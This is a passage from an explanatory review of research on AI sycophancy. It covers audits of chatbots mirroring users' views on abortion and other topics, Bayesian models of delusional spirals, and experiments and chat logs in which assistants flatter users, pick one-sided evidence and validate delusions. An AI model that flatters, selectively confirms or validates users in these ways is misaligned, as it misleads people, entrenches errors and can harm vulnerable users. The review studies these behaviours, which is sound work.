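The gaps were often largest where the user's claim was valid and agreement was the right response. But when users made moral claims that the grader considered invalid, Chatbot Arena's voters still favored agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters favored disagreement by 2.3 points. Training an assistant on votes like Chatbot Arena's could therefore teach it to side with users in moral disputes, even though the overall preference for agreement was weak.

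Training can also amplify a small bias. Many developers now use AI graders alongside human ones, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team trained copies of a small Llama model on 20 such sets of instructions and other copies on their opposites. The gap in inappropriate agreement between the two groups grew from 0.34 points after 10 training steps to 2.95 points after 1,000. The team had chosen those 20 values because they seemed likely to reward agreement, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that well-meant instructions can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often they do.

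### Six systems on abortion

Timoneda's audit is the most detailed test of political mirroring. It covers 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers, on abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In most of them, a scripted user revealed a randomly assigned view, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. All users asked the same final questions on a given topic, so differences in the answers must come from what users had revealed earlier or from chance.

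Two language models scored each answer on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that described both sides without endorsing a position counted as a refusal, not as a moderate one. The users' views ranged in five steps from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The table shows the share of answers that were refusals and, for the rest, how far the average answer moved toward the user's side with each step.

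| System | Refusals | Movement per step | Lowest and highest average for any group of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7% | 0.79 | 4.82 and 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 0.09 and 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 6.65 and 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 85% | 0.73 | 0.07 and 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 92% | 0.30 | not given |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | none | none |

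Every system that answered at all moved toward the user, but only GPT answered most of the time. Timoneda tested how much the refusals could matter by counting each one as the extreme answer that would most weaken the finding. Under that assumption, GPT still moved toward the user, but the other systems could have moved away.

Whether an assistant refused to take a position sometimes depended on the user. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. An analysis of stated positions alone would miss this unequal treatment, but mutual information would capture it if the calculation treated a refusal as one possible reply.

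DeepSeek and Mistral also took sides on abortion before declining most of the direct questions. DeepSeek's replies to the last of the user's four statements averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones, and Mistral's averaged 3.65 and 8.26. In reply to the same statement, Grok argued with strongly liberal users, telling them that the law should restrict abortion. Someone who tested only direct questions would conclude that DeepSeek and Mistral seldom expressed a view on abortion, although both had already done so earlier in the conversation.

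### How the topic changes the result

All six systems moved toward the user's view on pineapple pizza. Grok moved by 4.34 points on a ten-point scale for each of the two steps in the user's view from disliking pineapple to liking it, and even Claude moved by 1.88 points per step. An inability to adapt therefore doesn't explain why the systems moved less on abortion.

Timoneda explains the difference by the problems each kind of answer creates for the developer. Critics can quote a direct answer on abortion as the company's position. Agreeing with every user avoids that but looks manipulative once people compare answers, and refusing to answer makes the product less useful. Agreeing with users about pizza creates none of these problems.

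The trade-offs are different for settled questions, because a developer can defend a firm answer. On whether climate change is human-caused and serious, average answers from GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral differed by less than 0.2 points between strong skeptics and strong believers in the evidence. About half of Gemma's answers to skeptics took no position. Grok scored 9.64 with users who had revealed nothing but 6.78 with strong skeptics, and about a quarter of its answers to skeptics agreed with them outright. It moved back toward the scientific consensus when skeptics pressed for a direct answer. All six systems condemned Nazism, even to users who had defended it.

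A system's behavior on one contested topic doesn't reliably predict its behavior on another. DeepSeek refused most questions on abortion but answered most on Catalan independence, where it usually agreed with the user. Grok leaned toward Spanish unity regardless of the user's view.

New releases can change the pattern too. In February 2026, Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3, which averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users when it answered them and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. By July, Grok 4.3 still moved toward conservative users but no longer toward liberal ones. With refusals scored at the midpoint of 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72, so reporting only the average would have hidden most of the change.

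Timoneda's test gives the systems unusually clear cues, because users state their view four times just before asking their question. But the conversations ran through developer interfaces or on local computers, with no memory of earlier chats, so the test doesn't show how a commercial app uses a remark from three months ago.

### Other ways of leaning toward the user

An assistant can keep its position and still adapt to the user by changing what it stresses, how confident it sounds and which sources it recommends. *AI Pandering* (2026) measured some of these changes in ChatGPT and Grok. Language models played users with different politics and talked to the chatbots about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the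 same facts and recommended different news sources to users on the left and right.

The effect was strongest with the most extreme users and appeared early in the conversations. Sometimes the chatbots then encouraged users to act on their views in the real world.

These results seem to conflict with Timoneda's additional test on vaccine safety, in which most systems held firm, much as they did on climate change. The results may differ because the studies counted different things. An assistant can tell a worried parent that vaccines are safe and also call the worry understandable, dwell on rare side effects and suggest a skeptical news site. Timoneda would score the stated position, while *AI Pandering* would also count the validation and the choice of source.

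The range of 60 to 90% is the share of conversations in which the chatbot moved toward the user's views. It doesn't measure how far the chatbot moved, so a slight softening counts the same as a complete reversal. If replies drifted at random, about half of the conversations would still move toward the user, so 60% is much weaker evidence than 90%.

### The pull toward the center

Burn-Murdoch reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, March 2026). The analysis used tens of thousands of responses about policies and social beliefs from an American survey, which Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies as the Cooperative Election Study. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered conversations toward the center-left, and Grok steered them toward the center-right. All four steered people with the most extreme positions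 toward more moderate ones, and on average they still did so when they knew the user's politics. They almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism.

No actual person changed their mind in this analysis. James Rosen-Birch, a critic of the article writing in UnHerd (2026), explains that Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users, telling half of them what to believe on the basis of the survey. Burn-Murdoch then estimated each user's final position by giving their initial opinion a weight of 80% and the chatbot's answer 20%. If x is the user's position and a is the answer, the estimate is

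new position = 0.8x + 0.2a

Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% figure has no good basis. The experiment Burn-Murdoch cites for it tested chatbots instructed to persuade people, whereas ordinary assistants have no such instructions. Measuring how far real people move requires experiments on people.

Another weakness of the formula is that it can't make users at opposite extremes diverge, whatever the chatbot writes. It always moves the user toward the answer, so someone at the end of the scale can only move inward or stay put. If two users start at opposite ends, 10 points apart, their new distance is 8 points plus a fifth of the distance between the answers they receive. Even a chatbot that matched each user's view perfectly would leave them 10 points apart. The formula can make moderates diverge. For example, users at 4 and 6 who receive answers of 3 and 8 would end up 2.6 points apart instead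 of 2.

It is also unclear how extreme the "extreme" users were. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, reports, after an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, that the survey questions were chosen to separate Democrats from Republicans, and that the far-left end of the scale was essentially Barack Obama's position. If so, a chatbot that pushed users away from that end would be moving mainstream Democrats toward the middle, which is little evidence of how chatbots treat radicals.

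### How the same answers can do both

An assistant can mirror its users and still be more moderate than they are, as GPT's answers on abortion did in Timoneda's audit. Strong conservatives in the script want abortion to be illegal without exception (0 on the scale), and strong liberals want it legal without limits (10). The last row of the table applies Burn-Murdoch's formula to these users.

| | Strong conservative | Strong liberal |
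|---|---|---|
| User's position | 0 | 10 |
| GPT's average answer to users who revealed nothing | 6.79 | 6.79 |
| GPT's average answer to this user | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| User's position after 80/20 averaging | 0.96 | 9.68 |

GPT mirrored both users. Its answers were about two points closer to the conservative's views, and 1.6 points closer to the liberal's, than the answers it gives strangers. They were still more moderate than either user's views, so the formula brings the two users closer together, from 10 points apart to 8.7. If GPT had given everyone the same answer, they would have ended up 8 points apart. On these assumptions, mirroring weakens the pull toward the center by about a third but doesn't reverse it.

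The results for opinion coherence are similar. Converted to a scale from −1 to +1, the coherence between GPT's average answers and these two groups is about 0.55, compared with 0.41 if the replies are swapped at random among them. The replies match their own users better than chance, but much less closely than they would if GPT mirrored its users perfectly.

So the choice of measure explains much of the disagreement. If the user is at 0 and the assistant moves from 6.8 to 4.8, *AI Pandering* would count this as movement toward the user, and Burn-Murdoch's analysis would count it as a moderating influence.

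How studies score refusals can widen the gap between their results. An analyst who scores refusals at the midpoint would rate Gemma, which refused every question about abortion, as perfectly centrist. DeepSeek would also look fairly moderate, even though when it did answer strongly conservative users, its answers averaged 0.09, almost exactly those users' own position.

The result also depends on the baseline, which is what an assistant says to someone it knows nothing about. Partial mirroring from a central baseline leaves the answer between the center and the user's view. But if the baseline is already on the user's side, the user hears agreement even without mirroring. GPT's baseline on abortion is 6.79, so a liberal hears agreement from the start, while a conservative has to shift the answer a long way to hear their own view.

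Researchers don't agree on where those baselines are. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of almost 150,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics, GPT's texts were mostly neutral, and Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. A Washington Post test found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% and presented both sides in the rest. GPT's results may differ because of the country, the model version or the task, which in the Swedish study included writing essays, arguments and social media posts.

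The mix of topics matters for the same reason. If many of the questions concern factual claims, such as whether vaccines cause autism, most assistants will look like a moderating influence, because they stick to the evidence and contradict users who reject it. On value questions, assistants have more room to follow the user, and the outcome depends heavily on the system. On abortion, for example, a strong conservative would hear a compromise from GPT, no position from Gemma, and almost exactly their own view from Grok, if it answered at all.

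## Whether agreement hardens a user's opinion

An assistant can repeat a user's opinion every day for months without making the user surer of it. But a user who treats each agreeable reply as new evidence should become surer, even if they reason perfectly. Two groups of cognitive scientists have modeled mathematically how this could happen, and experiments with several thousand people have tested parts of the idea.

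### Examples made to fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a biased choice of examples. A user tells an assistant what they think is true, and the assistant responds with an example. An unbiased assistant takes its example from the world. A sycophantic one takes it from the user's hypothesis, so it offers whatever would be typical if the user were right. The user doesn't know about the bias and updates their beliefs with Bayes' rule:

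p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) · p(h)

The new belief in a hypothesis h is proportional to the old belief multiplied by the probability of seeing the example d if h were true.

Suppose users are trying to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. They consider two rules equally likely: a broad one, "three even numbers", and a narrow one, "three even numbers that go up by two". The broad rule is correct, and one in ten of the sequences it generates goes up by two.

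A user who guesses the narrow rule gets 8-10-12 from the sycophantic assistant. That sequence is ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one, so the user's belief in the narrow rule rises from 50% to 10/11, or 91%. A second example, such as 20-22-24, raises it to 100/101, or 99%. Both examples are genuine because they also fit the correct rule, so the user is mistaken only about how the assistant chose them.

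Suppose a thousand people do this, and half guess each rule. The 500 who guess the narrow rule all become 91% sure of it. The 500 who guess the broad rule each get a typical example of it, which rules out the narrow rule for 450 of them. The other 50 happen to get a sequence that goes up by two, so they also become 91% sure of the narrow rule. Everyone is more certain than before, but the average belief in the narrow rule is still 50% (550 × 0.909 / 1,000). With an unbiased assistant, 900 people would have ruled out the narrow rule after one example, and the average belief in it would have fallen to 9%.

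Batista and Griffiths prove that, for any set of hypotheses, people's average belief stays the same if they state each hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it. The examples then appear exactly as often as people already expect, so they can't shift the average belief of people who reason correctly. Individual beliefs do change, because anyone who keeps stating the same hypothesis keeps receiving support for it.

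This account holds even for unbiased users, but only if they are wrong about the assistant. A user who knew that the assistant had made up its example to fit their guess would learn nothing from it and stay at 50%.

### A longer conversation about one question

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model users who know about sycophancy as well as users who don't. Their simulated user talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the model vaccines are safe, but the user starts out undecided. Each round has four steps:

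1. The user states an opinion, with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, such as news reports. Each has a 60% chance of favoring vaccines, and would have a 40% chance if vaccines were dangerous.
3. The chatbot passes on one report. With probability π it gives whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, and makes it up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and describes it truthfully.
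4. The user updates their belief with Bayes' rule.

A naive user assumes that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth. For this user, every report against vaccines multiplies the odds that they are dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One report raises the user's belief in danger from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. The belief passes 99% once reports against vaccines outnumber reports in their favor by 12. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral.

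If the chatbot is always honest, fewer than 1% of users reach that point, because most reports support the truth. If it is always sycophantic, half of them do. The team ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 values of π, and spirals were significantly more common than with an honest chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. A simulated chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also led some users to false beliefs, but the sycophantic chatbot misled naive users more often at every value of π above zero. Sycophancy therefore adds to the effect of false information, because the user's belief affects the next report, which then affects the belief.

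Preventing the chatbot from making things up reduced the number of spirals but didn't eliminate them. The arithmetic shows why. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, an always sycophantic but truthful chatbot can support this whenever at least one of the two reports is unfavorable, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If the user says that vaccines are safe, it passes on an unfavorable report only when both are unfavorable, which happens 16% of the time. When the user's belief in danger is p, the chance of an unfavorable report is therefore

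0.64p + 0.16(1 − p)

This exceeds one half once p is above about 71%, and the replies then lead the user away from the truth more often than toward it. Three more unfavorable reports than favorable ones are enough to cross that threshold, even if every report is true.

### What knowing about sycophancy changes

Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows how the chatbot works but not how often it is sycophantic (π). This user first treats every value of π as equally likely, then estimates both π and the safety of vaccines from the replies.

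Informed users spiraled much less often. With a chatbot that could make things up, the rate was significantly above the honest baseline only when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 upward the rate fell, because a chatbot that nearly always agrees is easy to detect. The user then discounts what it writes and stays close to 50% confidence, avoiding a false belief but learning almost nothing. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate π at 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models, which is about where the risk starts to fall.

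The risk to informed users didn't fall in this way with a truthful chatbot. Spirals were significantly more common than at baseline from a π of 0.2 upward, and more common than with the chatbot that made things up. The researchers suspect that selected facts are harder to recognize as sycophancy than invented ones. A ban on false statements would therefore help naive users but could make sycophancy more effective against suspicious ones.

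However, the informed user's risk is small in absolute terms, and probability theory limits it. A user with a correct model of their source is like a gambler in a fair game, whose chance of ever multiplying their stake by 99 is at most 1 in 99. Averaged over all values of π, at most about 1% of informed users can ever become 99% sure of the falsehood. The model produces high rates only when users trust the chatbot more than they should. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a slight increase could harm many people, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million.

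Real users may also discount sycophancy less than the informed user does. Chandra and colleagues cite Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

The model includes no other source of information, so its user is completely segregated in the network researchers' sense. We can estimate how much this matters by counting each unfavorable report as one step toward the false belief and each favorable one as a step back. Once a naive user is nearly certain that vaccines are dangerous, each reply from the always sycophantic but truthful chatbot moves them 0.28 steps further on average (0.64 − 0.36). Each independent report moves them back 0.2 steps on average (0.6 − 0.4), so two independent reports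 per reply would reverse the drift. If the chatbot made things up whenever necessary, reversing the drift would take more than five independent reports per reply. This assumes that the user trusts the independent reports as much as the chatbot's, but someone in Nguyen's kind of echo chamber would not.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The correct rule was that all three numbers were even. Narrower guesses, such as "even numbers that go up by two", and broader ones both counted as wrong.

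The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five versions of the assistant. The table shows the results for four versions. Its confidence figures are the change in participants' ratings between the first and third rounds.

| How the assistant chose sequences | Example for someone who guessed "goes up by two" | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| To confirm the guess | 8-10-12 | 8.4% | +9.5 |
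| To contradict the guess | 2-8-14 | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | unrelated to the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| As it liked (default) | no set pattern | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Confidence fell most among the participants who learned the most. Random sequences kept contradicting participants' guesses, and almost five times as many people found the rule with them as with the default assistant. Directly contradicting each guess helped less, perhaps because a sequence such as 2-8-14 still increases and so doesn't rule out other wrong rules.

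The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on whether people discovered the rule. People gained confidence when the assistant confirmed their guesses and lost it when the assistant contradicted them, and the two groups differed by about one standard deviation. But 8.4% of the first group and 14.1% of the second found the rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More people dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses were confirmed. Dropout doesn't explain the random group's success, because even if 16% had dropped out and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25%.

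Flattery seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. In the fifth version, the researchers told the assistant to validate people's thinking enthusiastically but gave it no instructions about sequences. In that version, 11.8% of people found the rule, twice the rate for the default assistant. With roughly 100 people in each group, though, the difference is only about six people.

Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default assistant acts much like one told to confirm the user's guess, since the two produced statistically equivalent results. But GPT-5.1 has probably seen many descriptions of Wason's puzzle, and might offer 8-10-12 to anyone, whatever they guessed. Its sequences could then agree with users' guesses, and the results could match, without any mirroring. Researchers could check by swapping sequences between participants, as in the null model for opinions, and testing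 whether the sequences fit the new recipients' guesses equally well.

The experiment also doesn't directly test whether an existing opinion hardens. Participants had held their guesses for only a few minutes, and in the final rating they rated the rule they proposed in the third round, which could differ from their first. As Batista and Griffiths acknowledge, political beliefs have much more supporting them and may be harder to shift.

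### Gun control, abortion and other political questions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with OpenAI's GPT-4o in one of four groups, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, another with a chatbot instructed to question them, and a third with standard GPT-4o, without special instructions. The control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were about it, before and after the conversation.

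*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot raised the extremity of people's opinions by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These changes are small, but they followed one short conversation on a subject Americans have argued about for decades. The ratings came right after the chat, so they don't show whether the effect lasted.

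Standard GPT-4o did not make participants' opinions significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted it would. The October 2026 version of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also describes the research as finding no effect of standard models, and says the explicitly sycophantic and disagreeable versions only sometimes shifted opinions. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what a chatbot can do when told to agree than of what ordinary assistants do.

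Extremity differed by about five points between people who used the sycophantic chatbot and people who used the disagreeable one. Nearly half of that gap came from the disagreeable chatbot making people more moderate. Without the control group, researchers might have attributed the whole gap to sycophancy.

The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and tried to separate a sycophantic chatbot's validation from the facts it supplies. Some participants talked to a sycophantic version that gave facts supporting their view, and others to one that validated them without facts. The disagreeable chatbot also came in versions with and without facts.

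When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme views than those who talked to the disagreeable one. Without facts, there was no such difference. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drive the effect on extremity and certainty, while validation makes the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the rule-discovery experiment, where the choice of examples seemed to matter more than praise, and Chandra and colleagues' model, in which true but selected reports are enough to mislead. A measure of sycophancy that counts only compliments could therefore miss the part that changes opinions. But comparing the two chatbots that gave facts doesn't show how much of the difference came from the sycophantic one making views more extreme and how much from the disagreeable one making them less extreme.

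Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This supports an assumption in both formal models that naive users mistake a slanted selection of evidence for a fair one. It also suggests that people will discount a chatbot's arguments mainly when they disagree with them, which would leave them poorly protected if the danger comes from agreement.

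### Being in the right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied quarrels between people. They first compared the replies of 11 models with human judgments and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Even when readers of a Reddit forum had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

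The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined being a person whom the forum's readers had judged to be at fault in a quarrel, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what that person had done. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it in an eight-turn chat with an assistant that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

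| | First imagined-quarrel experiment | Second imagined-quarrel experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right, endorsing minus disapproving reply | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair, endorsing minus disapproving reply | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The last column is the most relevant to whether agreement hardens an opinion, because those participants discussed their own conflicts and already had a view of them. Participants who had just read about an imaginary quarrel had no settled view, so a reply could shape their opinion but hardly reinforce it. The effects were smaller for people discussing their own conflicts, though still large for a single conversation. Their belief that they were right averaged about 5.2 out of 7 after talking to the agreeable assistant and about 4.2 after talking to the disapproving one. The agreeable assistant endorsed users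 about as often as commercial systems do, so this result is more realistic than one from a chatbot instructed to agree with everything.

It is less clear which assistant caused the difference. The experiments had no group given a neutral reply, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* points out that they also had no group without a reply. The agreeable assistant may have hardened people's views, or the disapproving one may have softened them, as the disagreeable chatbot did on gun control. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral assistant, but greater certainty didn't seem to explain the sycophantic version's appeal.

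Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may help explain the effect. The one-sided chatbots similarly left out facts from the other side. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones. The analysis of the messages was exploratory, but a written apology is closer to real behavior than a rating is.

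Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the agreeable assistant 6 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Many called it "objective" or "fair", even when it had only repeated their own view. In the second experiment, some participants were told that a human wrote the reply and others that an AI did, although an AI wrote all of them. People trusted the supposed human more, but the replies affected both groups' judgment about equally. Labeling replies as AI-written is therefore unlikely to protect anyone. A warning that the assistant tends to agree with its users might work better, but these experiments didn't test one.

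### Months of conversation

All these conversations were short. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers much longer ones, with 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. The average was more than 20,000 messages per person, and some exchanged tens of thousands within a few months.

The researchers developed 28 categories by reading the logs, then had an AI model use them to label each message. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy. The chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. For example, one user speculated that a chatbot's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, and the chatbot called this a huge potential angle for AI research and philosophy. About half of the users developed pseudoscientific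 theories, such as ideas for traveling faster than light, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point.

Some of the patterns look like the feedback in Chandra and colleagues' model. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in the next three messages. Conversations in which either side had just expressed romantic interest went on more than twice as long as others. But a user who is already attached to the chatbot will both say so and keep talking, so this doesn't show that the chatbot's declarations prolonged the conversation.

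The study can't show how often chatbots cause delusions, because the researchers sought out people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them and kept only the logs with signs of delusion. They advertised a survey, asked for referrals, and received other logs from the Human Line Project, which supports such people. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their cases. Nobody knows how many other users the 19 in the study represent. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by late 2025, but that count may miss people who still believe in their discovery, since they have no reason to contact a support group.

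The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem for judging whether agreement caused the delusions. If chatbots flatter all heavy users in 70% of their messages, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 users became deluded while others didn't. Some of the labels also cover fairly ordinary behavior. The second most common form of sycophancy, found in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages, was summarizing what the user had just written to show understanding, which assistants do in many harmless conversations.

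The results may not apply to current assistants either. 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, which the UK government's AI Security Institute found to be notably more sycophantic than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-5 chats, another 11.8%, still showed sycophancy and delusions, but there were too few of them to compare the two models.

The logs do show that conversations of this kind happen and what chatbots write in them. In the experiments, researchers gave people an agreeable assistant for a few minutes and saw small or moderate changes. The users in the logs kept returning by choice, often to a chatbot they considered a friend or partner. Researchers can't ethically reproduce that in an experiment, so logs and interviews may remain the main evidence for the most severe cases.

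### Extremity, certainty and error

These studies measure different kinds of hardening. Extremity is how far an opinion is from neutral, certainty is how sure someone is of it, and error is how far it is from the truth. Someone may be completely certain that a city should keep half its bus lanes, a moderate position, while someone else wants to scrap them all but could easily be talked out of it.

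Greater confidence after talking to an assistant is not in itself a sign of harm, because certainty and error don't always rise together. In the rule-discovery experiment, the group that saw random sequences became less certain and found the right answer more often. But in the 30 decision tasks of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, people who consulted a mildly sycophantic chatbot became more confident and, on questions with a right answer, more accurate.

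None of the definitions of an echo chamber requires its members to be wrong, and neither Cinelli and colleagues' nor Kataoka and colleagues' requires them to be certain. Opinions becoming more extreme on both sides can help create the opposed camps that Cinelli and colleagues look for, but Kataoka and colleagues' definition could also fit a group of moderates.

Certainty still affects how easily someone could leave an echo chamber. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a naive user who is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous returns to 50% after one report favorable to vaccines, while a user who is 99% sure needs about 12. But opinion coherence and mutual information use only the positions people express. Someone who wants to scrap the bus lanes scores −1 whether they are 60% or 99% sure, so an assistant could make all its users much more certain without changing either measure.

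Most of the evidence concerns certainty. Both formal models and the rule-discovery experiment deal with certainty and error, and Cheng and colleagues' ratings of being in the right are closer to certainty than to extremity. Only Rathje and colleagues measured the extremity of political opinions, and their scale may have limited what they could find. People who already support or oppose gun control as strongly as the scale allows can't give a more extreme answer, though they can still become more certain.

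## Whether users with opposite views move apart

Suppose a supporter of gun control talks to an assistant for a month, and her support rises from 70 to 80 on a 100-point scale. Whether this adds to polarization depends on how her opponents' support changed in the same month. If it fell from 30 to 20, the two sides moved apart. If it rose from 30 to 40, the gap is still 40 points, and both sides have become more supportive of gun control.

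Something other than the assistant may widen the gap between users with opposite views. In an election year, people who never use chatbots might go from 40 points apart to 70. If the assistant's users also start 40 points apart but end up 60 apart, the assistant has kept them closer together than they would otherwise have been. To measure divergence, researchers therefore need people on both sides and a comparison group that had no chat. The assistant causes divergence if the gap ends up larger among its users than in the comparison group, and convergence if it ends up smaller.

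### Thirty decisions

The most direct measurement of this kind comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. The economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults for the study in March 2026. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as splitting $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, sharing a contest winner's prize with the loser, or rating a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation.

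Participants first said which way they leaned, such as toward savings or toward the fund. They then decided either immediately or after chatting for about three minutes with a standard assistant or a more sycophantic one. Every participant made decisions in all three conditions. Both assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the more sycophantic one had an extra instruction to make people feel confident about their leaning.

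The standard assistant was already biased. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and the extra instruction increased this to 59 points. To find out what the chats did to people's choices, Conlon and Schwardmann fitted this equation:

choice = a + b₀·Up + b₁·Chat·Up + b₂·Chat·Down + error

Up is 1 for people who first leaned toward the higher option (more money in the fund, for example) and 0 for everyone else, and Down is the reverse. Chat is 1 for people who talked to the assistant. The chat shifts the Up group's average choice by b₁ and the Down group's by b₂. It changes the gap between them by b₁ − b₂, so a positive difference means the groups moved apart. The table gives the results in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chat.

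| | No chat | Standard assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the assistant's arguments that favored the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Shift among people leaning up | – | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| Shift among people leaning down | – | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Gap between the two groups | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Change in the gap | – | −0.216 | −0.033 |

The standard assistant narrowed the gap between users with opposite views by about a fifth, even though most of its arguments supported what people already thought. The more sycophantic assistant left the gap almost unchanged, and its effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its users ended up farther apart than users of the standard assistant. Comparison with the no-chat group shows that this was mostly because the more sycophantic assistant didn't bring people together.

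The averages don't show who moved. Everyone may have shifted slightly toward the other side, or about one person in ten on each side may have switched to the other side's typical choice while the rest didn't move. Either would narrow the gap by a fifth.

Some of the convergence may also be an artifact. Three of the decisions had only two options, and someone who has already settled on one can only move toward the other. If a chat merely confused people, the result would therefore look like convergence. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those three choices with ratings of how certain people were, the estimated convergence fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations in the analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, but it was still clearly different from zero. On questions with a right answer, people also made smaller errors after a chat, which doesn't fit the confusion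 explanation.

The estimated effect was convergence in 25 of the 30 decisions, and it was at least marginally significant in ten. Only one decision, how much to pay for two bags of coffee, showed marginally significant divergence. With 30 tests at that threshold, chance would produce one or two such results in each direction. Moral decisions didn't differ significantly from others, and neither did decisions without a right answer.

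Few researchers expected this convergence. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to predict the effect of a sycophantic assistant. Of these, 82.3% predicted divergence, and only 10.0% predicted convergence at least as large as the actual result. Conlon and Schwardmann had just explained sycophancy to them, which may have made its dangers seem more important than usual.

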